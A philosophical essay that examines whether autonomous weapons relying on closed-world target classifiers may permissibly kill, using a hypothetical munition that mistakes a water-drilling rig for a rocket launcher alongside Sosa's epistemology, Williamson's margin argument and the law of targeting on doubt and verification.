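# Knowing the limits of one's own competence as a condition of permissible killing by autonomous weapons

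## The argument and the background it needs

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* quotes a US Department of Defense directive that defines the term in nearly the same way. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers have disputed for well over a decade whether anyone may use such weapons to kill people. One of the opponents' several arguments is that whoever decides to kill must be able to tell when a situation lies outside what they understand, and that a common type of target-recognition software cannot do this.

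Armed drones such as the Predator and the Reaper fall outside the definition because a crew on the ground still chooses each target. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) draws the line using the US Air Force's "kill chain", which divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro counts a system as autonomous when it automates the targeting or the engaging. Landmines are harder to classify because they kill without a further human decision but hardly select anything, since they explode under whatever presses on them. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow places mines at one end of a spectrum and human beings at the other, and reserves "autonomous" for weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why.

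Fairly simple weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, detects radar signals, compares them with a database of friendly radars and dives on any radar whose signal does not match. The roboticist Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objects that the Harpy cannot tell a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. The Phalanx, a ship's gun for shooting down missiles, has an automatic mode that checks whether an object is approaching the ship, could manoeuvre to hit it, and is moving at a speed within set limits. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, regards this mode as safe because only offensive weapons could meet the criteria.

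Those are narrow jobs. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats autonomy as an old issue and the spread of machine learning as the urgent one, because machine learning is being used in a wider range of military settings than earlier, more bounded weapons had to handle. The wider dispute is still heated. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which the International Committee of the Red Cross posted on its law blog on 3 December, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

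### How a classifier picks a target

Any weapon that selects its own targets has to apply distinction, a basic rule of the law of war that permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) quotes the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions on this rule. The protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one, so an attacker must be capable of doubt to comply.

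A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Suppose its designers have given it a classifier, a program that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a set of categories. They trained this classifier on pictures of three kinds of military vehicle: tanks, rocket launchers and supply trucks. For each image from the munition's camera, the classifier produces a number between 0 and 1 for each category, and these numbers add up to 1. The category with the highest number is the classifier's answer, and that number is its confidence.

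Suppose the commander has put tanks and rocket launchers on the target list but left off supply trucks because they aren't worth a warhead. The classifier labels the vehicle in an image "rocket launcher" with a confidence of 0.94, and because rocket launchers are on the list, the munition dives. Real systems have more stages, such as finding the vehicle in the image and following it from frame to frame, but the classification determines whether the vehicle counts as a target.

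Now a mobile drilling rig drives into view. It is a heavy truck with a steel mast folded along its back, and its crew drills wells for water. From above, the mast looks much like a set of launch rails. The rig is not a tank, a rocket launcher or a supply truck, but the classifier can return only those three labels, and its three numbers still have to add up to 1. It may well return "rocket launcher", in which case the munition attacks and kills the crew. It may also return "supply truck", in which case the munition flies on. The crew then survives only by luck, because the munition has not detected that the vehicle is of a kind absent from its training.

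The underlying premise, which engineers call the closed-world assumption, is that everything the classifier will meet belongs to one of the categories in its training data. *Open Horizons* (2025) gives an example where this holds, a program that sees only images from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with exactly ten classes, among them aeroplanes, cats, ships and trucks. Outside such a test, inputs from new classes turn up sooner or later, and the classifier's behaviour on them becomes unpredictable. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that traditional classification forces every input into one of the trained classes. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) sets the goal that any model should be able to answer "I don't know" to a request beyond its abilities, and adds that most models in practical use cannot.

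How much this matters depends on where the weapon operates. The Phalanx can use crude criteria because very little else flies at a warship at the speed of a missile. On land, it is much harder to assume that only targets will meet such criteria. Sparrow notes that a weapon against armoured vehicles must tell them apart from almost countless models of car and truck, with its sensors in motion, from many angles and in changing light. No training set will contain all of these models, and even a fairly ordinary vehicle such as a drilling rig could be missing.

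A correct category does not settle distinction either. In another of Sparrow's examples, children sometimes climb on decommissioned tanks in playgrounds. A classifier that returned "tank" for one of these would be right about the vehicle, but the attack would be an atrocity. Asaro objects in general to treating distinction as a sorting rule. Under the ICRC's guidance, whether a civilian has lost protection by joining in the fighting depends on whether the act is likely to cause enough military harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether the person designed it to help one side against the other. Labelling an image does not resolve these questions about intentions and consequences. So a situation can exceed a classifier's competence in more ways than the rig illustrates. The rig is the clearer case because the classifier fails at its own task of naming what is in the picture.

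### The argument in four steps

With this background it is possible to state the argument against leaving the choice of targets to such a weapon:

1. A decision to kill is permissible only if whoever makes it can recognise when the situation lies outside their competence, and holds fire then.
2. A classifier built on the closed-world assumption cannot recognise this.
3. When an autonomous weapon fires, its classifier has in effect made the decision to kill.
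4. So it is impermissible to leave the decision to an autonomous weapon that relies on such a classifier.

Step 1, the limits condition, is a moral claim that would apply to a sniper as much as to a machine. Step 2 is a technical claim, which mathematics and experiment can test.

Step 3 is the odd one, and it depends heavily on the words "in effect", because a classifier has no intentions and weighs nothing up. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey argues that if the law forces a negligent care-home owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature, nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision when they had it installed. One could likewise say that only the people who launch the munition make decisions, not the classifier.

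A defender of step 3 can say, without claiming that the classifier has a mind, that no person considers this particular vehicle between activation and impact, and that whether the munition attacks it depends on the classifier's output. Asaro takes this coupling of an automated process to lethal force to be the central moral issue. But the argument is valid only if "decision" means the same thing in steps 1 and 3. On the most promising reading, the decision is whatever process determines whether to attack a given target. The limits condition then requires that process to include a capacity to recognise an unfamiliar case and stop. The classifier itself need not have this capacity, because other parts of the weapon, or people, could supply it.

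The conclusion is also narrower than a ban on military AI. It does not apply to a classifier that only advises a soldier, which is how Asaro favours using any technology that can tell civilians from combatants better than people can. It would also no longer apply to a weapon that could recognise its own limits. The dignity objection still would, because it condemns killing by machine even when the machine picks the right target. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) finds that objection in Asaro, Human Rights Watch and the former UN investigator Christof Heyns. The conclusion also differs from the worry about gaps in responsibility, which Sparrow raised in *Killer Robots* (2007) by asking whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. Even if an officer agreed to answer for every strike, the munition would still mistake the rig for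 a launcher.

### Who has held which part

The four steps combine claims that different authors made for different purposes. Asaro and Sharkey come closest to step 2. Asaro argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons will cope badly with the confusion of war because designers must program them in advance and they can learn and adapt only a little. He quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who warned in 2011 that even fairly sophisticated algorithms may fail in "situations outside their intended design parameters". Sharkey held that robots lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that distinction requires, and in *Killing Made Easy* he cites Major Daniel Davis, an American officer, for the view that a machine "cannot sense something is wrong". Devitt reads both men as objecting that autonomous weapons "are not adaptive to changing morally relevant features of their operational environment".

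However, a weapon that cannot adapt might still recognise its limits. A munition that could not respond sensibly to a drilling rig might still detect that the rig was unfamiliar and break off its attack. Davis's remark is closer to step 2 than the general complaint about adaptation is. Asaro bases his case for a ban on people's duty not to delegate the decision to kill, even to a machine that measurably outperforms them, so he would object even to a weapon that recognised its limits perfectly.

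The closest source for step 1 is Devitt, who thinks autonomous weapons deserve trust only if their knowledge of "the world, themselves, and their context of use" is good enough to justify what they do. The important word here is "themselves". She also proposes a design in which lethal targeting requires a more reflective kind of knowledge than navigation does. Her stated aim, though, is to guide design and legal review, and she declines to argue for or against the weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a related "tracking" condition, which requires a system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. A munition that treats a rig as a launcher fails to track the facts, whether or not anything in it could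 have noticed the error.

Two recent works take related positions. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, calls the ethical challenge "fundamentally epistemic", meaning that it concerns knowledge, and argues that the law of war presupposes capacities for judgement that current AI lacks. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader who once authorised fire on the wrong position, asserts that in close ground combat "AI structurally cannot replace what a human can do". He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. He thinks AI lacks judgement and that more data and computing power would not supply it. His claim is broader than step 2 and harder to test.

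### Which replies attack which step

Most of the technical replies are objections to step 2. Engineers can set the weapon to hold fire whenever the classifier's confidence falls below some level, or add a separate test that flags images unlike the training data. On this view, either measure may let the weapon as a whole recognise a limit that the classifier alone cannot. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes the confidence threshold as a common technique that assumes unknown inputs will receive low probabilities. If the classifier labels the rig a rocket launcher with 0.94 confidence, that assumption has failed. Another reply is that step 2 is true of older classifiers but not of the newest systems, because general-purpose models can describe an image in open-ended language and are not limited to a fixed list of categories. If this is right, the argument applies only to an older generation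 of software.

One objection to the limits condition is that human soldiers may not meet it either. Heller (2023) contends that critics of autonomous weapons assume a human combatant who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Frightened, exhausted people often misjudge how well they understand a situation. If the condition rules out their decisions too, it forbids a great deal of killing that the law of war permits, a result most opponents of autonomous weapons do not want. The strength of this objection depends largely on what "can" means in step 1, since a soldier who sometimes fails to recognise a limit may still have the ability to do so.

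Anyone who thinks the commander makes the real decision will dispute step 3. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and to define what appropriate human judgement means throughout the engagement process. On that approach, the commander who chooses the area, the hour and the target list could satisfy the limits condition for the munition by sending it only where every vehicle it might meet belongs to one of its three categories. Before launch, the commander would need good grounds for believing that no drilling crew will drive into the area.

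## What it means to know the limits of one's competence

All of these replies depend on what it takes to recognise a limit. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives a detailed account of this, which he develops through examples of archers and ball players and then applies to belief. Devitt draws on his account in her proposals about weapons.

### Choosing which shots to take

Sosa assesses an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, skilful if it manifests the archer's ability, and "apt" if it hits because of that ability. A shot can be accurate and skilful without being apt. Greco, in a review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* (2021), gives the example of a well-aimed arrow that one gust of wind blows off course and another blows back.

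Sosa gives the example of the huntress Diana. Unlike an archer on a range, she must decide which targets to shoot at, and may do better to let a distant animal go in bad light. In a 2011 passage that Henderson and Horgan (2013) quote in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, Sosa calls this ability a "meta-competence for target and shot selection". A shot is "fully apt", the highest grade, only if the archer's judgement of the risk guides it.

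The limits condition requires a correct judgement of one's limits to guide the decision. Carter, in *De Minimis Normativism*, imagines the basketball player Stephen Curry practising free throws late at night. Curry has learned to spot the signs that his muscles are about to fail. He sees correctly that they have not done so yet, but flips a coin to decide whether to shoot. He scores through skill, and he judged the risk correctly, but he based his decision on the coin flip instead of that judgement. Similarly, a soldier who notices that a vehicle is unlike any she knows, but holds fire only because of a coin toss, has recognised the limit without acting on it.

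Sosa (2015) says in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action* that a proper judgement of the risk covers skill, shape and situation. A driver who is asleep or drunk still has her skill but is not in shape to use it, and her situation is suitable only if the road and the weather are. A task can therefore be beyond someone because she never learned it, is too exhausted to do it, or is attempting it in fog. The munition that encounters a drilling rig may have a working camera and a clear sky, but it lacks skill because its training did not extend to rigs.

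Sosa similarly distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to be right, through competence, in taking that belief to be apt. Sosa thinks most everyday knowledge does not need this, but that law courts, laboratories and doctors' offices require it. The underlying abilities divide in the same way. First-order competence is the ability to do a task reliably under suitable conditions, such as identifying vehicles by daylight. Second-order competence is the ability to judge whether one's first-order competence is sufficient for the case at hand. Sosa allows this judgement to be quick and even subconscious.

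A person can have the first-order ability without the second-order one. Carter's *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing* discusses Sosa's example of a patient at an eye test who thinks he is guessing at the smallest letters, yet gets them right year after year. Sosa counts this as a low grade of animal knowledge. Carter doubts that it is knowledge at all, because the patient's own doubts count against it. Either way, a sniper who identified faces like this would be accurate every time, but she would be firing on what she took to be a guess, and she would have fired even if her guesses had been unreliable.

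Carter also distinguishes two ways of misjudging one's range. One is to be oblivious to its limit, like a basketball player who shoots from just inside his reliable range but would also have shot from a step further back, because he has no idea where that range ends. The other is to be mistaken about the limit. Diana, after a good deal of wine and in twilight fog, thinks she will probably miss a rabbit, but she shoots anyway and hits it because she is better than she thinks. The munition resembles the player. When it dives on a real rocket launcher it acts within its competence, but it would have dived on the rig in the same way. Diana fails the limits condition differently, since she believes she is past her limit and does not hold back.

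### Calibration, modesty and timidity

People are calibrated if 90% of the judgements they make with 90% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Suppose a lookout has learned to identify nine of the ten equally common kinds of vehicle in her region. If she attaches 90% confidence to every identification, and gets the nine familiar kinds right and the tenth wrong each time, she is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which vehicles she is getting wrong.

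A person can be modest about her abilities in general without knowing which cases are difficult for her. A surgeon who tells every patient that surgeons make mistakes is right, but the remark is as true before a routine operation as before one she has never attempted. If she knew her limits, she would treat the two operations differently.

Timidity is easy to mistake for knowledge of one's limits because it produces some of the same behaviour. An archer who is reliable at fifty metres but never shoots beyond five will rarely exceed her competence, even though she hasn't found out where it ends. Sosa argues similarly that someone could avoid false beliefs by suspending judgement arbitrarily, but that suspending it wisely also requires giving weight to the truths one would miss.

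### Why the condition cannot demand perfect self-knowledge

One might think that a person who really knew her limits would always know whether she knew something. Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) contains a well-known argument that nobody meets this standard. Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a distant tree which is, say, 666 inches tall. He can see that it is not 0 inches tall, but he cannot judge its height to the nearest inch. The argument needs three assumptions:

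- **Margin:** for every number *i*, Magoo knows that if the tree is *i* + 1 inches tall, then he does not know that it is not *i* inches tall. His eyes aren't good enough to rule out a height only one inch from the true one.
- **Deduction:** Magoo knows whatever follows from the things he knows.
- **Knowing that one knows:** whenever Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it.

Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, so he also knows that he knows this. By the margin assumption, he knows that he would lack this knowledge if the tree were 1 inch tall. He can deduce that the tree is not 1 inch tall. By repeating these steps, he can rule out 2 inches, then 3, and eventually know that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. At least one assumption must therefore be false, and Williamson rejects the assumption that people who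 know something always know that they know it. A defender of that assumption can reject the margin assumption instead, but must then explain how Magoo's blurred view could let him distinguish heights so finely.

Suppose an archer becomes too unreliable at fifty metres, and her estimates of distance have a margin of error of five metres. At fifty-one metres she may be unable to tell that she has passed her limit, however honest and attentive she is. The same is true of any person or instrument that measures imperfectly, so the limits condition could not be met if it required whoever decides to know in every case whether they have passed their limit.

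It can still require caution near the limit of competence. If the archer shoots only at animals that look closer than forty-five metres, she will never shoot from beyond fifty, although she will let some good shots go. She can hold back without knowing that a shot is beyond her competence, as long as she notices that it is not clearly within it. This works because distance is a single scale, so she can leave a buffer. It is much less obvious how to leave one around the set of vehicles a person can identify.

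### Doubt between categories and cases that fit none

The patient in the eye test hesitates between E and F. If the optician adds the Russian letter Я to the chart, a patient who knows only the Latin alphabet may notice something odd and say it is none of the letters she knows. Or she may read it as R without hesitating.

A patient reading an eye chart who hesitates between E and F assumes that the right answer is one of the letters she knows. A patient who has never seen the letter Я and confidently reads it as R makes the same assumption. Only a patient who answers "none of these" has questioned it. How much doubt a person feels is therefore a poor guide to whether the case is a new one.

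A launcher half hidden under a tarpaulin would be an ambiguous input, because it belongs to a known category but could plausibly be a supply truck. The drilling rig is a novel input. All three of the munition's categories are military, so in this example only novelty can lead it to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Confusing a supply truck with a launcher would at worst waste a warhead. If the designers had added a category for civilian lorries, ambiguity would be dangerous too.

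The two problems also need different remedies. A closer look will often settle whether a letter is an E or an F. Someone who has never heard of drilling rigs may look harder at the folded mast and only become surer that it is a set of launch rails. It would help her to consider that there might be vehicles she has never heard of, and to have some idea of how a launcher should look, so that she could notice where this vehicle differs.

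### What one may take for granted

Nobody can check everything that might go wrong, so in his 2021 book Sosa allows performers to rely on "default assumptions", a notion that *Reflection and Security* (2019) applies to human performance generally. A fielder running for a catch under floodlights assumes that the lights will stay on. Even if they nearly fail and stay on only by luck, the catch is just as good, and the fielder is not negligent in ignoring the danger.

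Sosa's fighter pilot, Simone, is often in a simulator but takes each session for a real mission. As Greco reports, Sosa grants that she has knowledge when she really is flying, even the reflective knowledge that guides her judgement. But Sosa holds that her knowledge is not "secure", because she could so easily have been in the simulator. He does not count the same kind of luck against the fielder's catch.

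Someone who kills, like the pilot, has less excuse for relying on luck than the fielder does. If the lights go out, the fielder drops a ball, but if a shooter's assumption about a target is false, somebody who had no part in taking the risk may die. Sosa's question about the fielder is partly whether the catch still counts as the fielder's achievement, whereas the question about a killing is what the shooter should have checked for other people's sake. Yet even a careful sniper assumes that no earthquake will strike as she fires, so some assumptions must be permissible.

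Sosa holds that a performer may ignore threats to background conditions, meaning whatever must hold for the skill, shape and situation to be in place at all. Carter objects that good performers monitor some of these conditions. Normal blood sugar is a background condition for chess, because a player cannot be alert without it, yet professionals watch theirs during long games. Letting performers ignore whatever does not concern their activity does not help either. Carter points out that in principle everything concerns an inquirer, so this rule would let an inquirer ignore almost nothing. A person trying to establish what a vehicle is and who is in it is an inquirer in this sense.

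Carter proposes a different test, under which performers must attend to a risk if failure would break a rule that sustains their practice and the practice's ordinary checks could easily reduce the risk. Basketball players should not shoot when too tired, and they can check for the usual signs of tiredness, so they must. They may ignore the chance that an anaesthetic gas is leaking from a hole in the court, because no check that makes sense in basketball would reveal it.

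On this test, a soldier may not ignore the risk of meeting a drilling rig. Attacking its crew would violate distinction, and ordinary checks, such as watching what the people around the vehicle are doing, would often reveal the mistake. The soldier might be allowed to ignore the chance that a water company has bought an old launcher and is using it, unaltered, to carry pipes. But the test is weaker when the people at risk are outside the practice. Carter takes from the philosopher John Turri the idea that a rule sustains a practice if the value of following it explains why people keep following it. An army that cared only about speed might have no such rule against shooting at unfamiliar vehicles, and the test would then excuse its soldiers.

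### Whether judging the risk improves the shot

Sosa holds that performances in general are better when a competent judgement of the risk guides them. Sylvan disagrees in *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?*, using the case of a former professional skateboarder who has not been on a board for fifteen years. Friends bet him $50 that he can no longer do a trick, and if he fails he must buy them all a dinner he can't afford. He accepts with brazen and unjustified confidence, and does the trick perfectly. Sylvan thinks that the decision was poor, but that better grounds for confidence would not have made the trick any better.

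Sosa replies that one can assess the attempt as well as the deed. A good tennis player weighs the risks and rewards of each stroke, so one can ask whether a shot was well chosen. Sylvan answers that a badly chosen stroke is usually one the player could not make reliably, which is already a first-order failing. Sosa has also suggested treating beliefs as policies, which seem worse when they ignore apparent risks. Sylvan accepts that such policies are worse, but denies that they are less skilful.

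The limits condition can survive this objection because it applies to the decision to kill, not to marksmanship. Sylvan agrees that the skateboarder may have decided badly and allows that some skills rule out negligence. A babysitter who ignores evidence that the child is about to come to harm is not a skilful babysitter, even if the evidence turns out to be misleading. In this respect, choosing whom to shoot looks much more like babysitting than skateboarding.

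Henderson and Horgan object from the opposite direction. They think all knowledge, even animal knowledge, requires sensitivity to risk, but they deny that this sensitivity has to involve a belief about one's own beliefs. Their example is a biologist who identifies birds at a glance and has also absorbed which species live in which forests. In an Appalachian cove forest, she is inclined to call a bird a pine grosbeak, but her training holds her back because that species would be very unusual there. She doesn't need to think about her own reliability. Sosa could reply that his second-order judgement may be subconscious, which brings the two views closer, though he still requires a judgement about the first-order judgement.

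The biologist is the more useful model for the limits condition. If a trained inhibition is enough, an exhausted soldier need not stop to reflect on what she knows, and we cannot rule out a weapon merely because it has no thoughts about itself. The test is whether something in the process detects that the case is unusual and stops the attack. From here on, "second-order competence" means an ability to respond to the limits of a first-order skill, with or without a belief about them.

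A further criticism concerns how far the judgement of risk must guarantee success. Carter credits Kelp and colleagues with observing that if a fully apt shot requires awareness that it will be apt, the shot must seemingly be safe from failure. That conflicts with the claim that the fielder is free to ignore the floodlights. Carter suggests requiring an assessment of the risk instead of awareness, since an assessment can be competent without being infallible.

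### Three strengths of the condition

The limits condition applies to those who can "recognise" when a situation lies outside their competence, and its strictness depends on what that word means. On the strictest reading, whoever decides to kill must know for certain, in every case, whether they are within their competence. Williamson's margins make this impossible. A condition this strict would forbid killing by snipers as well as by autonomous munitions, so it could not show that anything is wrong with autonomous weapons in particular.

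A more moderate reading requires responsiveness, a disposition to notice signs that one has passed a limit and to hold fire because of them. Someone who misses a very faint sign, or who fires when there was none, need not have violated the condition. It remains open how faint a sign must be for missing it not to count as a violation, and how often frightened people notice and act on even plain signs. Signs can also be misleading. Suppose an armourer wrongly tells a sniper that her rifle's sight is misaligned, and she ignores the warning, fires and hits. Sylvan would distinguish the objective risk, which was low, from the risk relative to her evidence, which was high. On the responsiveness reading she did something wrong, because she would presumably have ignored a correct warning too.

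The weakest reading requires only that one reliably stay within one's limits, by whatever means. Henderson and Horgan discuss Sosa's example of an inspector who must judge the colour of a surface inside a guarded compound. Every surface that looks red in the grounds outside is really white under red light, but his hosts bring him in blindfolded and never let him see those surfaces. He makes no mistakes, although he might not notice trick lighting if he met it. The Phalanx is in a similar position at sea.

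If reliability were enough, a classifier that could not detect novelty would satisfy the limits condition as long as it never encountered anything novel. Whether it met the condition would then depend on where people deployed it, not on whether it could recognise its own limits. The argument against autonomous weapons therefore requires the responsiveness reading, on which the munition must be able to respond to whatever distinguishes a drilling rig from a rocket launcher, even though its designers never trained it on rigs.

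## Why killing might require knowing one's limits

Few drivers could say exactly where their competence ends, and nobody concludes that they must all stop driving, so a defender of the limits condition has to explain why killing is different. The most developed explanation begins with what an attacker must believe about a target before firing.

### Doubt and verification in the law of war

Article 50(1) of the 1977 protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) makes a similar presumption about objects that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

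The protocol does not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss 2019) traces this gap to the 1970s conference that drafted the protocol. Delegates rejected an Australian amendment that would have presumed people to be civilians until something else established their status. They also rejected a Belgian and British amendment that would have dropped the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. Schmitt and Schauss infer from what states have long done that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt. Under the British manual, only "substantial doubt" counts in a person's favour, and this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used a standard of "reasonable certainty".

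The doubt rule only partly supports the limits condition, because people who are unaware of their limits feel no doubt. A soldier who had never heard of drilling rigs might confidently mistake one for a rocket launcher. The duty to verify is more useful, since it applies to confident attackers too. But it requires only what is feasible, and a soldier who doesn't know that rigs exist may check the wrong things. She could confirm that the vehicle has a long steel structure on its back and think that she had verified the target.

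### What an attacker has to believe

On the moral question, Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that soldiers may not intentionally kill someone unless they reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. If they cannot reach the certainty they need, they must hold their fire. Schmitt and Schauss report a later version of the view, in which a belief is reasonable only if the case for regarding the person as a lawful target is clearly stronger than the case for regarding them as protected. The evidence must also be good enough to justify forming a belief at all instead of suspending judgement.

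This second requirement comes close to the limits condition. In the case of the rig, the classifier's output may point overwhelmingly towards "rocket launcher", so the balance of evidence looks fine. But its designers never trained it on rigs, so its output is too poor a basis for any belief about this vehicle, and noticing this takes second-order competence.

Haque's threshold is only a minimum, and he requires more certainty when less is at stake in the attack. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced", Haque's highest grade of certainty, that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack roughly three people, he need only be reasonably confident of this, and if they seem about to attack many more, a reasonable belief is enough. Haque also requires soldiers to take whatever risks are needed to reach the required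 certainty. Since a munition has no life to lose, the people who launch it have less excuse for not having it fly lower and check the target again.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) argues, in reply to Haque, that the threshold should be a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. This would suit machines, because nobody would have to decide whether a munition believes anything. But a test that only compared the evidence on each side would let the munition attack the rig, because all its evidence favours a launcher. Preventing this would mean restoring Haque's requirement that the evidence be good enough to judge by.

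### Why weighing costs and benefits does not avoid the problem

Schmitt and Schauss hold that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, so they reject a fixed threshold. In their formula, the value of the effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, must exceed the harm of hitting the wrong target, multiplied by the probability of that harm. They warn against applying the formula mechanically, since nobody can measure these values precisely.

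For a strike on a single vehicle it becomes simpler. Assume that the warhead is equally likely to destroy the vehicle whatever it is, and that destroying a real launcher would certainly bring the desired effect. Let *V* be the value of that effect, *H* the harm of killing civilians by mistake, and *p* the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly. The attack is then lawful if

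*V* × *p* > *H* × (1 − *p*).

Haque objects that balancing approaches in general would permit soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians. Under the formula, if *V* is ten times *H*, the attack is lawful whenever *p* exceeds one in eleven, so a soldier could shoot someone who was 90% likely to be a civilian. Haque thinks such approaches overlook the moral difference between killing a person and letting one die.

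Whoever is right about that, the formula is only as reliable as the value of *p*. Suppose an officer uses the classifier's confidence of 0.94 as *p*. The attack is then lawful as long as the launcher is worth more than about 6% of the harm of killing the crew. But if only 40% of the unfamiliar vehicles that the classifier labels as rocket launchers are launchers, *p* should be 0.4, and the launcher would have to be worth more than one and a half times that harm. Someone, or some part of the weapon, has to detect that 0.94 is the wrong number for this vehicle.

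*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) rejects a threshold for killing modelled on the criminal court's "beyond a reasonable doubt". Lazar prefers to build moral prohibitions into decision theory, which weighs possible outcomes by their probabilities and so also requires probabilities that fit the case. The limits condition therefore doesn't depend on Haque being right about thresholds.

### Whether a belief beyond one's competence can be justified

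The limits condition follows from a requirement of justified belief only if beliefs formed outside one's competence are unjustified, which is not always true. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a military building and relying on a data feed that has always been accurate. The enemy has secretly taken over the feed, but in Devitt's version it happens to show correctly that civilians are walking past. Suppose instead that it shows an empty street, and the soldier fires and kills them. She could no longer judge whether the street was empty, but she had no sign of this. Most people would say that her belief was justified and that she was unlucky.

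One response is to adopt reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A strict reliabilist could say that the soldier's belief stopped being justified once the enemy controlled the feed. But reliabilism doesn't require believers to be able to tell whether their processes are reliable, so it gives no reason to demand second-order competence. The other response is to make justification depend on the evidence the believer had. Second-order competence then matters, but the soldier's belief may be justified after all.

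A more defensible premise is that a belief formed outside one's competence is unjustified if one missed signs of being outside it that one should have noticed, or skipped checks one should have made. This implies that the soldier who attacks a rig while its crew are unloading water pipes in plain view has an unjustified belief, but it does not imply the same about the soldier with the corrupted feed. The premise therefore supports the responsiveness reading of the limits condition, but no stricter reading.

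*Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) gives only partial support to even this weaker premise. Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely it seemed that the victim would be innocent. In one of his cases, a demolition worker called Allie hears on the radio that a sniper is firing from her building. She looks through a telescope, sees a man, Bruce, with what looks exactly like a rifle, and is 99% sure he is the sniper. She blows up the building and kills him, but he was holding a camera with a long lens. Allie has violated his right to life, but Lazar thinks she would have wronged him more gravely if she had seen him only dimly and thought it 80% likely he was innocent. Going ahead at those odds would have shown greater disrespect for him and left his safety more to luck.

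However, Lazar counts only the probability that the killer sincerely and sanely assigns. Suppose Allie is about to demolish a building in central London when she hears a human cry from inside, and sincerely takes it for the call of a bushbaby, a small African primate. Lazar calls this very stupid, but thinks that going ahead shows no more disrespect than if the risk had been as low as she thought. On this view, a killer who is oblivious to his limits likewise shows his victim no disrespect by taking a risk he is unaware of. Lazar allows that Allie may have acted wrongly by failing to learn what her evidence supported. If the oblivious killer's fault is of this kind, the limits condition has to rest on a duty to find out the limits of one's competence.

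### Taking on a task beyond one's skill

Professions whose mistakes can kill already impose such a duty. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, tells doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States restricts engineers to their areas of competence. A surgeon who attempted an operation she had never learned would be at fault even if the patient recovered. Lazar similarly says that a surgeon who operates while very drunk acts worse than one who is merely tipsy, even if the very drunk surgeon miraculously removes the tumour.

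In one respect the case for such a duty is stronger in war, because the drilling crew have not agreed to be put at risk and cannot benefit from it, whereas a patient has usually agreed to the operation and stands to gain from it.

There are exceptions. A doctor at a roadside accident may attempt something she would never try in a hospital, because the patient will die if nobody does. Soldiers under fire are often in that position, and the British proviso about protecting troops seems to reflect this. This excuse is much weaker for a munition searching a road for vehicles, because no soldier's life depends on its attacking at once.

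The codes also apply to people, not to instruments such as scalpels. The analogy therefore shows that it is wrong to undertake an attack beyond the competence available, but the person who does wrong may be the commander who launched the munition. Whether the commander's own knowledge could then be enough is a separate question.

It is also unclear why professions have this rule. One practical explanation is that patients cannot easily judge a surgeon's skill and a regulator cannot attend every operation, so the surgeon has to notice when a case is too difficult for her. If a hospital could guarantee that she would never meet such a case, the rule would serve little purpose. On this explanation, the codes support the limits condition only where difficult cases may arise without warning.

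### A harm that nobody can undo

People usually discover the limits of a skill by exceeding them. An archer who misses from sixty metres learns to shoot from closer. Someone who kills the wrong person may also learn from it, but too late for the victim. Devitt writes that if an incident occurs with a weapon like the Phalanx, its parameters are altered to make it safer. That is sensible engineering, but it does not help anyone killed in the incident.

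Holding fire, on the other hand, usually leaves both options open. The munition can circle and look at the vehicle from another side, or wait to see what its crew do. But being able to wait is of little use unless something in the process can tell when to do it, since a munition that waited before every attack would run out of fuel.

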